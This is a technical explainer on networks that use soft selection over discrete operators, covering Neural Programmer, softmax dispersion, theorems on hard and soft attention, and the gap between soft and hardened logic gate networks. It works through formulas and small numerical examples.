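# Networks that mix continuous and discrete computation: why soft selection over operators makes them hard to explain, verify and evaluate

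## How a network can combine learned weights with discrete operators

A neural network is a chain of numerical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the list of these slopes is called the gradient. Gradient descent uses it to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The method needs functions that are smooth or nearly smooth.

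Some tasks contain steps that are not smooth, such as counting the rows of a table, finding the largest value in a column or switching a logic gate. Each gives one result or another, with nothing in between. Ordinary networks learn such steps badly. In *Neural Programmer*, Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever (2015) trained standard recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one item at a time) on easy arithmetic questions about a column of four to seven numbers. The best accuracy was close to 80%, and it fell to 30% when the test numbers ran from −50 to 50 instead of −10 to 10.

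One remedy is to build the exact step into the network as an operator, a component with a fixed meaning such as "count" or "first row", and train only the part that chooses which operator to run and on what data. The sequence of chosen operators and arguments is a program. With this design the same team reached 100% on the column questions. But choosing an operator is also a discrete step, so gradient descent has the same difficulty with the choice as it had with the exact step. Designers usually respond by running all the operators during training and averaging their outputs, then running only one operator when the system is in use. This produces two different networks with the same weights, and an explanation, formal proof or test score that holds for one may not hold for the other.

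### Why a discrete choice gives no gradient

Suppose a component returns 1 if its score $s$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Moving $s$ from 2.0 to 2.1 leaves the output at 1, so the slope there is zero. The output changes only at $s = 0$, where it jumps and the slope is undefined. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (Niculae, Corro and colleagues, 2023), a survey of training methods for such components, uses this example to introduce the general case, in which a network picks the highest-scoring of many options (the argmax). Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so one zero slope removes the training signal for every weight that fed into the choice.

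Softmax is the usual replacement. It turns a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k)}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 2.1 raises its weight to 0.69, so training has a slope to follow. No weight is ever exactly zero or one. Dividing all the scores by a small number, called the temperature, brings softmax closer to selecting a single operator, but as the temperature approaches zero, the function becomes flat almost everywhere and the useful gradient disappears.

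Soft selection runs every option on the input $x$ and averages the outputs $o_i(x)$ with these weights, which gives $\sum_i p_i\, o_i(x)$. Hard selection runs only one option, usually the one with the largest weight. Soft selection is a relaxation of hard selection, meaning a continuous function that replaces a discrete one so that gradients can pass through it.

Replacing a choice with an average works only if the next step can accept an average. Niculae and colleagues give program code as a case where it cannot, since a compiler cannot run a text that is 60% one program and 40% another. They also point out that averaging two large, dissimilar modules requires running both, which loses the computational savings that choosing one was meant to provide. Soft selection over operators therefore requires each operator to work on fractional inputs as well.

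Other methods can also train a network that makes a discrete choice. REINFORCE samples one option according to the weights and adjusts that option's probability in proportion to the resulting loss. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but varies widely between draws. The straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to Geoffrey Hinton and describes as biased, makes a hard choice in the forward pass and treats it as the identity function in the backward pass. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores before applying a softmax. Each draw is differentiable and, at low temperature, close to a single sampled option.

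### The parts of Neural Programmer

Neural Programmer uses soft selection and is small enough to write out in full. It takes a question and a table as input, and it learns from the final answer alone, without labels for which program to use. The 2015 version worked on synthetic questions about random numbers. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of natural-language questions about Wikipedia tables with 11,321 training examples. The description below follows the 2016 version, except for the selector and history equations, which come from the basic 2015 model.

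A recurrent network reads the question word by word and condenses it into a vector $q$. A second recurrent network, the history network, keeps a vector $h_t$ that summarises the selections made before step $t$. From these two vectors the selector computes two sets of softmax weights at every step, one over operators and one over columns:

$$\alpha^{op}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U \tanh(W^{op}[q; h_t])\big), \qquad \alpha^{col}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(P \tanh(W^{col}[q; h_t])\big)$$

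Here $[q; h_t]$ is $q$ and $h_t$ joined end to end, and $W^{op}$ and $W^{col}$ are learned matrices. Each row of $U$ is a learned vector for one operator, and each row of $P$ is a vector computed from one column's name. An operator scores highly when its vector points the same way as the current state. The later version also gives the selector an attention vector, which is a weighted summary of the question's words, and a flag for every column that contains a cell matching a phrase in the question. Without these flags, accuracy on the development set (questions held out for tuning) fell from 34.1% to 31.1%.

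After each step the history network receives the operator vectors and the column vectors, both averaged with the weights just computed. Soft selection thus enters the network's memory as well as its output. The whole cycle runs four times. There are 15 operators:

| Operator | What it computes |
|---|---|
| count | the number of selected rows |
| argmax, argmin | the selected row with the largest or smallest value in a column |
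| >, <, ≥, ≤ | the rows whose cell passes a comparison with a number from the question |
| select | the rows whose cell matches a phrase in the question |
| most frequent entry | the rows whose cell holds the commonest entry of a column |
| first, last | the first or last selected row |
| previous, next | the rows just before or just after the selected ones |
| print | the selected rows' cells in one column, as the answer |
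| reset | all rows |

Reset doubles as a way of doing nothing, so a program that needs only two operators can fill the first two steps with it.

### The row selector and the two kinds of answer

Information passes from step to step through the row selector, a list $r_t$ with one number per table row. It is a mask: a value of 1 means that the row is in, 0 that it is out, and soft selection allows everything between. Before the first step every entry is 1. Afterwards

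$$r_t[i] = \sum_{j=1}^{C} \alpha^{col}_t(j) \sum_{o \in A} \alpha^{op}_t(o)\, o_t[i][j] \;+\; \sum_{o \in B} \alpha^{op}_t(o)\, o_t[i]$$

where $i$ is the row, $j$ is one of the $C$ columns, and $o_t$ is the output of operator $o$. Group $A$ holds the eight operators that need a column (argmax, argmin, the four comparisons, select and most frequent entry). Group $B$ holds the five that do not (first, last, previous, next and reset). Count and print do not appear in the formula because they write to the answer instead.

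The operators themselves must cope with fractional masks. For a table $\Pi$, argmax computes

$$\max\Big(0,\; r_{t-1}[i] - \sum_{k} \big[\Pi[i][j] < \Pi[k][j]\big]\, r_{t-1}[k]\Big)$$

The square bracket equals 1 when row $k$ has a larger value than row $i$ and 0 otherwise. With a hard mask, each selected row starts at 1 and loses 1 for every selected row with a larger value, so only the top row stays at 1. The `first` operator similarly subtracts the mask entries of all earlier rows.

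Two variables hold the output. The scalar answer is for numbers that the network has to compute, and the lookup answer is for cells copied out of the table:

$$\text{scalar}_t = \alpha^{op}_t(\text{count}) \sum_{i} r_{t-1}[i], \qquad \text{lookup}_t[i][j] = \alpha^{col}_t(j)\, \alpha^{op}_t(\text{print})\, r_{t-1}[i]$$

Training treats $\text{lookup}_4[i][j]$ as the probability that cell $(i,j)$ belongs to the answer. The scalar answer cannot be interpreted this way. For example, if six rows are selected, a weight of 0.5 on the count operator yields 3, which is neither the count nor a probability.

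### Learning from an answer without its location

The synthetic data from 2015 marked the answer's position whenever the answer was a table cell, but real datasets contain only the answer itself. If the answer is "Brazil" and Brazil appears under both "host" and "winner", the training example does not show which cell is the right source. If the answer is 3, it could be a count of rows or the value of a cell.

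Neelakantan and colleagues changed the loss to deal with both ambiguities. For a number $y$ the loss is the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{scalar}_4 - y)^2$, divided by the number of rows in the table. For a list of items $a_1, \dots, a_N$, let $S_n$ be the set of all cells that match item $a_n$, and let $G$ be the set of cells in the answer. In a table with $M$ rows and $C$ columns,

$$L_{lookup} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \min_{(i,j) \in S_n} \big(-\log \text{lookup}_4[i][j]\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{MC} \sum_{(i,j) \notin G} \log\big(1 - \text{lookup}_4[i][j]\big)$$

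The minimum keeps only the matching cell with the highest probability. The second sum grows when the network gives weight to cells outside the answer. When the answer is a number that also occurs in the table, the final loss is a soft minimum of the scalar and lookup losses, which is a smooth approximation of the smaller one. The lookup loss is multiplied by 50 to bring the two onto a similar scale.

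This makes training possible, but it does not determine which program is correct. The minimum strengthens whichever matching cell is ahead, even if it is ahead by accident, and any program that outputs the right words gets a low loss. In one example from the 2016 paper, the trained network correctly answered "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?" using select, next, last and print, but the paper notes that this program is reliable only if select matches a single entry.

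### One question worked by hand

Consider the question "which nation earned the most gold medals" and an invented table of three nations. The intended program is reset, reset, argmax (gold), print (nation). It has the same shape as the program that Neural Programmer found for "which section is longest?", with kilometers and name as the columns. (Some later work writes "max" for argmax.)

With hard selection, the two resets leave the mask at (1, 1, 1). In the gold column, two rows have higher values than Kenya and one has a higher value than Norway, so argmax sets both to 0 and leaves Cuba at 1. Print then copies that mask into the nation column, so the answer is Cuba.

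Suppose training is still under way. At step three, the selector gives argmax a weight of 0.7, first 0.2 and reset 0.1. It also gives the gold column a weight of 0.9 and the silver column 0.1. At step four, it gives print a weight of 0.9 and puts all the column weight on nation.

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Hard mask after step 3 | Soft mask after step 3 | Soft lookup answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
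| Kenya | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Cuba | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Norway | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Kenya gets 0.20 of its 0.37 for being in the first row, 0.10 from reset, and 0.07 for leading in silver. The lookup loss before rescaling is about 0.48. Raising the step-three score of argmax lowers this loss at a rate of 0.20, and raising that of first increases it at a rate of 0.22. The next update therefore shifts weight from first to argmax, as a designer would want.

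The outcome depends on the order of the rows. Suppose the same table is sorted by gold medals, with Cuba first, then Norway and Kenya, and every weight stays the same. The operator `first` now also returns Cuba, without needing a column, while `argmax` still has a tenth of its column weight on silver. Raising the score of `first` now lowers the loss (at a rate of 0.02) and raising the score of `argmax` increases it (at 0.01), so gradient descent moves towards the wrong program. If gold later takes all the column weight, the two operators produce identical masks, and this example gives no basis for choosing between them.

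*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) found that a trained Neural Programmer did something similar, answering this same question correctly with the operators reset, previous, first and print.

### What the system achieved

The 2015 version of Neural Programmer answered 99.1% of questions about synthetic ten-column tables, even though more than a third of the question templates in that test were absent from training. Training was delicate, and the team added random noise to the gradients to make it work. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) also reports better performance with the noise in all its Neural Programmer experiments.

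Real tables were much harder:

| System | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval system | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Simple semantic parser | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| Full semantic parser | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Neural Programmer, single model | 34.1% | 34.2% |
| Neural Programmer, 15 models combined | 37.5% | 37.7% |

A semantic parser translates a question into a formal query. The parsers in the table relied on hand-written rules, which Neural Programmer did not use. Two purely neural systems scored far lower on development questions. A sequence-to-sequence network, which writes out its answer token by token, reached 8.9%, and a pointer network, which picks out table cells, reached 4.0%. Both figures come from reduced sets of questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A single Neural Programmer model scored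 53% on its training questions, which suggests heavy overfitting. The highest achievable score was also below 100%, because an earlier check of 200 questions had found 21% unanswerable due to annotation errors and similar faults.

Neural Programmer uses hard selection at test time. Its score of 34.2% is therefore that of a hardened network, the discrete network that results from replacing every soft selection in a trained network with a hard one, while the training loss measured only the soft network. Training with hard selection from the start would avoid this mismatch. Neelakantan and colleagues tried this with REINFORCE, but the model failed to learn. They say this is probably because the search covers millions of programs for each question and almost never finds one that earns a reward. With 15 operators and four steps, there are $15^4 = 50{,}625$ operator sequences even before any columns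 are chosen. They also describe a very similar system from the same period, the neural symbolic machine, which was trained with REINFORCE using two operators and three steps. The failure may therefore be due more to the size of the search than to REINFORCE.

Large language models have since become the main approach to the task. *TabTracer* (2026) lists scores on WikiTableQuestions of 78.6% for Qwen3-32B answering directly and 83.9% for the same model inside an agent system called Table-Critic. However, *TableRouter* (2026) reports only 47% to 61% for its own method on tables of more than 100,000 rows from another benchmark.

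### Two meanings of "baseline"

The literature on these systems uses the word "baseline" for two unrelated things. In the results above, it means a competing system used for comparison. Neelakantan and colleagues call the semantic parsers and the two purely neural networks baselines because Neural Programmer's score is hard to interpret without theirs.

In work on explanation the word means an input. An attribution divides a network's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed, and many methods measure the contributions against an input that carries no information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced one such method, uses "baseline input" in this sense and, for a model that classifies questions, takes a vector of zeros in place of the words. Mudrakarta and colleagues use an empty question and leave the table as it is. The same paper also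 writes "baseline prefix" for harmless phrases such as "please answer", which it puts in front of questions as a control for phrases chosen to mislead the network. A reader of that one paper thus meets both meanings. (Work on REINFORCE adds a third, a number subtracted from the loss to reduce the scatter of the gradient.)

Using separate names avoids the confusion. A reference input is the uninformative input against which a method measures an attribution. A comparison system is the rival model or control condition against which one judges a score. Changing the reference input can change the explanation of a network without changing its answers or accuracy, whereas changing the comparison system affects only how good the accuracy looks.

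## What the mathematics says about averaging over operators

How much soft selection matters depends on how far its weighted combination of outputs is from the outputs of the individual programs. Neural Programmer's formulas are simple enough to calculate this difference by hand.

### An answer that no program returns

Suppose the mask keeps five rows before the last step, and the selector gives count a weight of 0.6. The scalar answer is 0.6 × 5 = 3.0. If the correct answer is 3, the squared loss and its gradient are both zero, so training does not change these weights. The hardened network runs only count and answers 5. Unless some cell of the table holds a 3, no choice of final operator returns 3 from this mask.

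REINFORCE, by contrast, samples a single operator. With probability 0.6 the network draws count and answers 5, for a loss of ½ × 2² = 2. Otherwise the scalar answer stays at 0 and the loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5. The average loss is 3.0, compared with 0 for the soft network. The difference always equals half the variance of the sampled answers, so the soft squared loss does not penalize spreading weight over operators that give different answers.

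This affects a sizeable share of the questions, since Neelakantan and colleagues report that 30.7% of the development questions their network answered correctly had programs ending in count. The selector does not receive the number of selected rows, and a weight of 0.6 fits only tables in which the answer is three fifths of that number, so varied training data work against the false solution. The lookup loss is safer because it approaches zero only when the weight on print, the weight on the right column and the mask entry of the right row all approach 1.

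### Operators applied to fractional masks

The count example involves an undecided choice of operator, but a fractional mask causes a separate problem even when that choice is certain. For example, a column might have the values 10, 6 and 3 and a mask of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. If the mask values are treated as independent probabilities that each row is selected, argmax returns the row with value 6 when that row is selected and the row with value 10 is not, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Neural Programmer's formula subtracts instead, giving that row 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

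| Value | Mask | Neural Programmer's argmax | Average over independent discrete masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.036 |

Count gives 1.3 both ways, because the expected number of selected rows is just the sum of the probabilities.

The figure of 0.3 is the lowest probability compatible with the mask. It would be correct if the row with value 10 were included only when the row with value 6 was too. If the two rows overlapped as little as possible, the probability would be 0.6. The formula therefore never overstates a row's chance of being the maximum, but it can understate it by a lot. It also brings back the difficulty that soft selection was meant to remove. For the row with value 3, the expression inside max(0, ·) is −0.9, so a small change in the mask leaves the output at zero.

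### When averaging is exact

A simple condition guarantees that the soft pass equals the average over sampled programs. Let $z_t$ be a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the option drawn at selection $t$, let $p_t$ be the softmax weights for that selection, and let $F$ be the output of the resulting program. If the draws are independent, and $F$ is linear in each $z_t$ while the others stay fixed, then

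$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(z_1, \dots, z_T)\big] = F(p_1, \dots, p_T)$$

We can show this by averaging over $z_1$ first, with the other selections held fixed. By linearity, the average can move inside $F$, which replaces $z_1$ with $p_1$. Because the selections are independent, this leaves the distribution of $z_2$ unchanged, so the same step works for $z_2$ and every later selection. The argument still works when $F$ multiplies different selections together, but it fails when $F$ multiplies a selection by itself. For example, a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has an average square of 0.4, while the square of its average is 0.16.

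Attention over images follows the same pattern. The survey *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021) describes two versions of an image-captioning model. Hard attention picks one image region at random and uses its vector, while soft attention uses the expected value of that vector. This expectation is exact because the vector is linear in the attention weights, but the recurrent network that then generates the caption is nonlinear.

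Neural Programmer's operators divide as follows:

| Operators | How the output depends on the incoming mask | Average preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| count, print, previous, next | linearly | yes |
| select, most frequent entry, >, <, ≥, ≤, reset | not at all | yes |
| argmax, argmin, first, last | through max(0, ·) | no |

(The comparisons belong in the middle row only if the number they compare with is fixed. A threshold averaged from two numbers in the question would break the condition as well.)

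A designer could replace the subtraction in argmax with a product, multiplying a row's mask entry by one minus the entry of every row with a larger value. This gives the 0.42 from the example, but it is correct only if rows enter the mask independently, and in Neural Programmer one choice of operator usually sets many rows at once. Suppose a table has two rows with the values 10 and 6, and the previous step put half its weight on `first` and half on `last`, so the mask is (0.5, 0.5). Every sampled program keeps exactly one row, so argmax returns the row with value 6 half the time. The product formula gives that row 0.25, and Neural Programmer's formula gives it 0. In general, computing the exact average requires running every possible program separately, and there are far too many to run.

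The error can grow with the length of the table. Neelakantan and colleagues' trained network sometimes applies `first` to rows found by `select`, as in its program for "what team is listed previous to belgium?" (`select`, `previous`, `first`, `print`). Suppose, in a simplified case, that a table has 51 rows and only the last matches the question. One step gives `select` a weight of 0.98 and `reset` 0.02, and the next step runs `first`. Before `first` runs, the matching row has a mask entry of 1 and each of the other fifty has 0.02. `First` subtracts all the earlier entries, which leaves the matching row with 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0, while the top row keeps 0.02. The soft network therefore gives the wrong row the higher mask entry, although 98% of sampled programs, and the hardened network, return the right one. A table of this size is within the training range, since the network was trained on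 tables of fewer than 100 rows.

Independence fails because of the history network, regardless of what the operators do. A sampled run feeds this network the vector of the one operator it drew, so the weights at the next step depend on the draw. The soft pass feeds it an average of the vectors. If drawing select always led to print, and drawing reset always led to count, sampling would produce only those two pairs. The soft pass would compute a single set of weights for both cases, perhaps half print and half count, so it would also mix in select followed by count and reset followed by print.

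Even when the condition holds, it relates the soft network only to an average of programs, not to the hardened network. In the count example it holds exactly, since 3.0 is the average of 5 and 0 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, but the hardened network still returns 5. The hardened network also doesn't always return the answer that sampling would produce most often. If three operators have weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the last two select the same row, sampling returns that row 60% of the time, but hard selection runs the operator with weight 0.4.

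For a fixed input, all these discrepancies shrink as each selection puts more of its weight on one option. Their size in trained networks has to be measured experimentally, but there is a mathematical limit to how far softmax can concentrate its weights when there are many options.

### Softmax disperses as options multiply

Let $n$ options have scores that differ by at most $D$, and let $s_1$ be the highest. Every other score is at least $s_1 - D$, so the largest weight satisfies

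$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + \sum_{k=2}^{n} e^{s_k}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + (n-1)\,e^{s_1 - D}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

For $D = 5$ the bound is 0.94 with 10 options and 0.13 with 1,000. To allow a top weight of 0.9, the spread $D$ must be at least $\ln(9(n-1))$, which is about 4.8 for Neural Programmer's 15 operators and 9.1 for 1,000 options. The bound therefore has little effect on a short, fixed list of operators, but it matters when the network selects among things whose number grows with the input, such as the rows of a long table or the words of a long text.

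Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call this effect dispersion and prove a slightly looser bound, $e^{D}/n$ at temperature 1. Their main theorem concerns transformers, the architecture of most current language models. In a transformer's attention operation, each position takes a softmax-weighted average of vectors from other positions. If the inputs come from a finite vocabulary, the layers are continuous and the temperature is fixed above zero, the spread of scores $D$ stays bounded as the text gets longer. This is because continuous layers map a bounded, closed set of vectors to another such set, and an average of vectors stays within their range. As $n$ grows, every attention weight therefore eventually falls below any given level.

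"Eventually" could be very far off, so the same team measured the spreads in two Gemma language models on a text of about 4,000 tokens. In the model with 2 billion parameters, the spread averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 across attention heads (the separate attention units within each layer). Dispersion at this length therefore depends heavily on the head, because the bound limits a head with the average spread to 7% of its weight on any one token but allows the head with the widest spread up to 99.8%.

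Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network with one attention head to find the item with the highest priority in a set and report a property of it. Training used sets of at most 16 items. They then tested it on larger sets, with and without a correction that lowers the temperature when the weights are too spread out and leaves the trained parameters as they are:

| Items in the set | Softmax as trained | With adaptive temperature |
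|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The correction recovers at most four percentage points. On a harder benchmark, which presents thirty textbook algorithms as text, Gemma 2B did better on nearly every algorithm with adaptive temperature, but there the team had to fine-tune the model with the correction in place.

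Hard selection avoids dispersion by definition, but hardening a trained network helps only when its scores already rank the options correctly. Veličković and colleagues argue that sharp weights require large parameters, which encourage overfitting, and that an overfitted network may give the highest score to the wrong item, in which case zero temperature makes the result worse. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, a single-author preprint, separates dispersion from wrong scores on the same retrieval task. One network there compares items with each other and counts the rivals that outrank each one. Trained with a soft count, its accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same weights and a hard count, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested. In ordinary softmax networks, the learned scores themselves were off by a few thousandths of the priority range,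 which does no harm among 16 items but decides the outcome among thousands.

The other common remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor $\beta$ (the inverse of the temperature) that grows with the number of options. *TabICLv2* (2026), a model that makes predictions from tables, does this with its attention because the weights otherwise flatten out on longer inputs. Many methods make $\beta$ proportional to $\log n$, as the bound above would suggest if the spread were fixed. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, prove that the right rate depends on how many rivals crowd the top score. Writing $N_n(t)$ for the number of options within $t$ of the top, the critical scale for $\beta$ is

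$$\Lambda_n = \sup_{t>0} \frac{\log N_n(t)}{t}$$

If $\beta$ grows more slowly than $\Lambda_n$, the difference between the two largest weights goes to zero, and if it grows faster, all the weight ends up on one option. When every other option scores below the top one by the same gap $\Delta$, $\Lambda_n = \log n / \Delta$, so halving the gap doubles the $\beta$ needed. In practice, the growth rate also varied between models. Qwen-7B-Chat did best on texts beyond its training length when $\beta$ grew roughly as $(\log n)^2$ or faster, while a small GPT model trained from scratch learned a rate closer to $\sqrt{\log n}$.

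### What hard attention can compute

Attention is soft selection over positions, and theorists have studied at length what changes when the selection is hard. They use two definitions of hard attention. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on the position with the highest score, choosing the leftmost or rightmost if several tie. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

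Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, determine which languages a class of transformers with unique-hard attention can recognise. A language here is a set of strings, and a network recognises it by accepting those strings and no others. The transformers have no position embeddings (vectors that mark a word's place in the text), and each position can attend only to positions on one side of it, excluding itself. They recognise exactly the star-free languages, which can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without a repetition operator. The set of strings ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free, because it contains exactly the strings that start with a, end with b and never contain aa or bb. The set aa, aaaa, aaaaaa and so on is not star-free, because recognising it requires telling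 even lengths from odd ones.

The proof uses a small programming language called B-RASP, in which every value is true or false. Its attention step finds the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and reads the value there, much as Neural Programmer's `first` and `last` pick out a row. Every B-RASP program compiles into a hard-attention transformer, and every such transformer decompiles into a B-RASP program. Decompiling is possible because each position copies a single vector at each layer, so only finitely many different vectors can occur, however long the string. Averaging would produce infinitely many values, such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For this class of networks, hard selection therefore guarantees that some program describes the whole network exactly. That program may still be unreadable, since the further translation into temporal logic, a notation for statements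 such as "a has held since the last b", passes through a form that can be exponentially larger.

Yang and colleagues state that their results do not apply to softmax attention. They defend hard attention as a model partly by citing parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Unique-hard attention cannot compute parity, and although soft attention can with hand-set weights, transformers fail to learn it in practice.

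### Simulating hard attention with soft attention

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, studies when a soft-attention transformer can reproduce a hard-attention one at every input length with one set of parameters. A lemma that Michael Hahn proved in 2020 shows why this is difficult. It applies to soft-attention transformers whose parameters do not depend on the input length $n$, whose position embeddings are bounded and whose other layers can magnify a difference only by a fixed factor. In such a transformer, changing one input symbol changes any output by an amount of order $1/n$. This makes it hard to chain steps together, because if one module's outputs for true and false differ by only $1/n$, the next module cannot treat them as 1 and 0.

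A simulation must therefore give up one of these assumptions. Yang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature to $1/n$ is enough to simulate every transformer in the star-free result, and so is letting the position embeddings grow in proportion to $n$. The construction keeps the error of each attention step below 1/4. An ordinary feed-forward layer then rounds values below 1/4 to 0 and values above 3/4 to 1, which stops errors from accumulating. Neural Programmer has no such rounding between its operators, so fractional masks pass from one to the next.

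Rounding to true or false is impossible for average-hard attention in general, where intermediate values need not come from a finite set. Here the result depends on the gap $\gamma$ between the top score and the next one below it. If the vectors entering a layer are off by $\epsilon$, the vectors leaving it are off by at most

$$K x_{\max} \left( n\, e^{-\gamma/\tau} + \frac{x_{\max}}{\tau}\, \epsilon \right)$$

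where $\tau$ is the temperature, $K$ is a constant of at least 1 and $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). Lowering the temperature shrinks the new error in the first term but increases the multiplier on the inherited error in the second. With 1,000 positions and a gap of 0.1, bringing $n e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ down to 0.01 takes an inverse temperature of about 115, and the bound then multiplies any inherited error by at least 115. A low enough temperature still works for any fixed number of layers. If the gap shrinks as $1/n^k$, the inverse temperature has to grow at most in proportion to $n^k \log n$, with a constant that is exponential in the number of layers.

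Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which blurs the distinction between soft and hard attention. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that once $e^{-\gamma/\tau}$ rounds to zero, softmax and average-hard attention give identical weights. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), earlier work by Jerad and colleagues showed that limits on unique-hard attention also apply to softmax transformers of fixed precision.

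### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

The simulation theorems start from a hard network and construct a soft one that matches it. Designers of systems like Neural Programmer instead train a soft network and then harden it. The theorems don't guarantee that hardening preserves the computation, because a trained network may depend on its averages, as with the 0.6 weight on count. One could still apply the error bound to a hardened transformer by establishing how large its score gaps are. Yang and colleagues prove that a positive gap exists for every input length, since there are only finitely many strings of each length. But the gap may be tiny, and checking every string soon becomes impossible as the length grows.

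The theorems also prove that suitable weights exist, but do not show that gradient descent finds them. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own results and notes that transformers are hard to train on some tasks for which it constructs exact solutions.

The closest link between theory and training so far comes from C-RASP, a programming language built around counting that describes part of what softmax attention can compute. In experiments reported in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised reliably to strings of up to 500 when a C-RASP program existed for the language, and consistently failed when none did. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) identifies an exception,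 a family of parity languages that C-RASP can define but on which trained transformers fail even in small cases. It is also unclear how much testing would be enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP programs and transformers in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings must be to guarantee correct behaviour at every length.

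## Experiments comparing soft networks with their discrete versions

How much performance a network loses when it is hardened depends on the weights that gradient descent found, so the loss has to be measured. Logic gate networks are unusually well suited to this measurement because their operators have no weights of their own and, in the basic design, training adjusts only the choice of operator. Hardening therefore changes only that choice.

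### Logic gate networks

A logic gate takes two bits and returns one. Each of the four input pairs has two possible outputs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 gates, including AND, OR, XOR (1 when the inputs differ), the constants 0 and 1, and gates that copy or invert one input. Felix Petersen and colleagues showed in 2022 how to train a network of such gates by gradient descent. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Each neuron reads two outputs of the previous layer, chosen at random before training and then fixed. Formulas that accept fractions replace the gates, so AND becomes $ab$ and XOR becomes $a + b - 2ab$. The neuron applies softmax to 16 scores $z_i$ to get weights, then takes the weighted average of the 16 formulas' outputs. Hardening keeps only the gate with the largest score. For example, with weights of 0.7 on AND and 0.3 on OR, the inputs 1 and 0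 give 0.3 before hardening and 0 afterwards. The network converts an image to bits before the first layer. The neurons of the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total.

As in Neural Programmer, the soft output can differ from the average over sampled networks. Here the difference arises when two branches from the same neuron meet again. Suppose a neuron splits its weight evenly between the constants 0 and 1, two later neurons copy its output, and a fourth applies XOR to the copies. Every sampled network returns 0 because the copies always match, but the soft network returns 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

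Engineers want these networks for their speed. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran one on a reprogrammable chip, where it classified handwritten digits with 99.38% accuracy in 6.48 nanoseconds per image. Only the hardened network can run this way, so the soft one is used only for training.

### Four gaps between the trained network and the best discrete one

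When the hardened network performs badly, the cause may be the training, the relaxation or the hardening. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) separates these causes. $R_{soft}(q)$ is the expected loss of the soft network with gate weights $q$, and $R_{hard}(g)$ is the expected loss of a discrete network with gates $g$. A star marks the lowest loss that any network of that kind can reach, and $\hat g$ is the hardened network.

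| Gap | Definition | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | $R_{soft}(q) - R^*_{soft}$ | zero or positive |
| Relaxation gap | $R^*_{soft} - R^*_{hard}$ | zero or negative |
| Discretization gap | $R_{hard}(\hat g) - R_{soft}(q)$ | either |
| Discrete optimality gap | $R_{hard}(\hat g) - R^*_{hard}$ | zero or positive |

The relaxation gap cannot be positive, because every discrete network is also a soft network with all its weight on single gates. The first three gaps add up to the fourth. For example, suppose the best soft network has a loss of 0.20, the trained one 0.23, its hardened version 0.26 and the best discrete network 0.22. The first three gaps are then 0.03, −0.02 and 0.03, and the fourth is 0.04. If hardening had not changed the loss, the discretization gap would be zero, but the discrete optimality gap would still be 0.01.

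Of the four, only the discretization gap is easy to measure, since it takes just two test runs. The other three are defined relative to the best network, which nobody can find by search because there are too many to try. Yousefi and colleagues estimate that their CIFAR-10 network has about 10 to the power of 3.7 million possible gate assignments.

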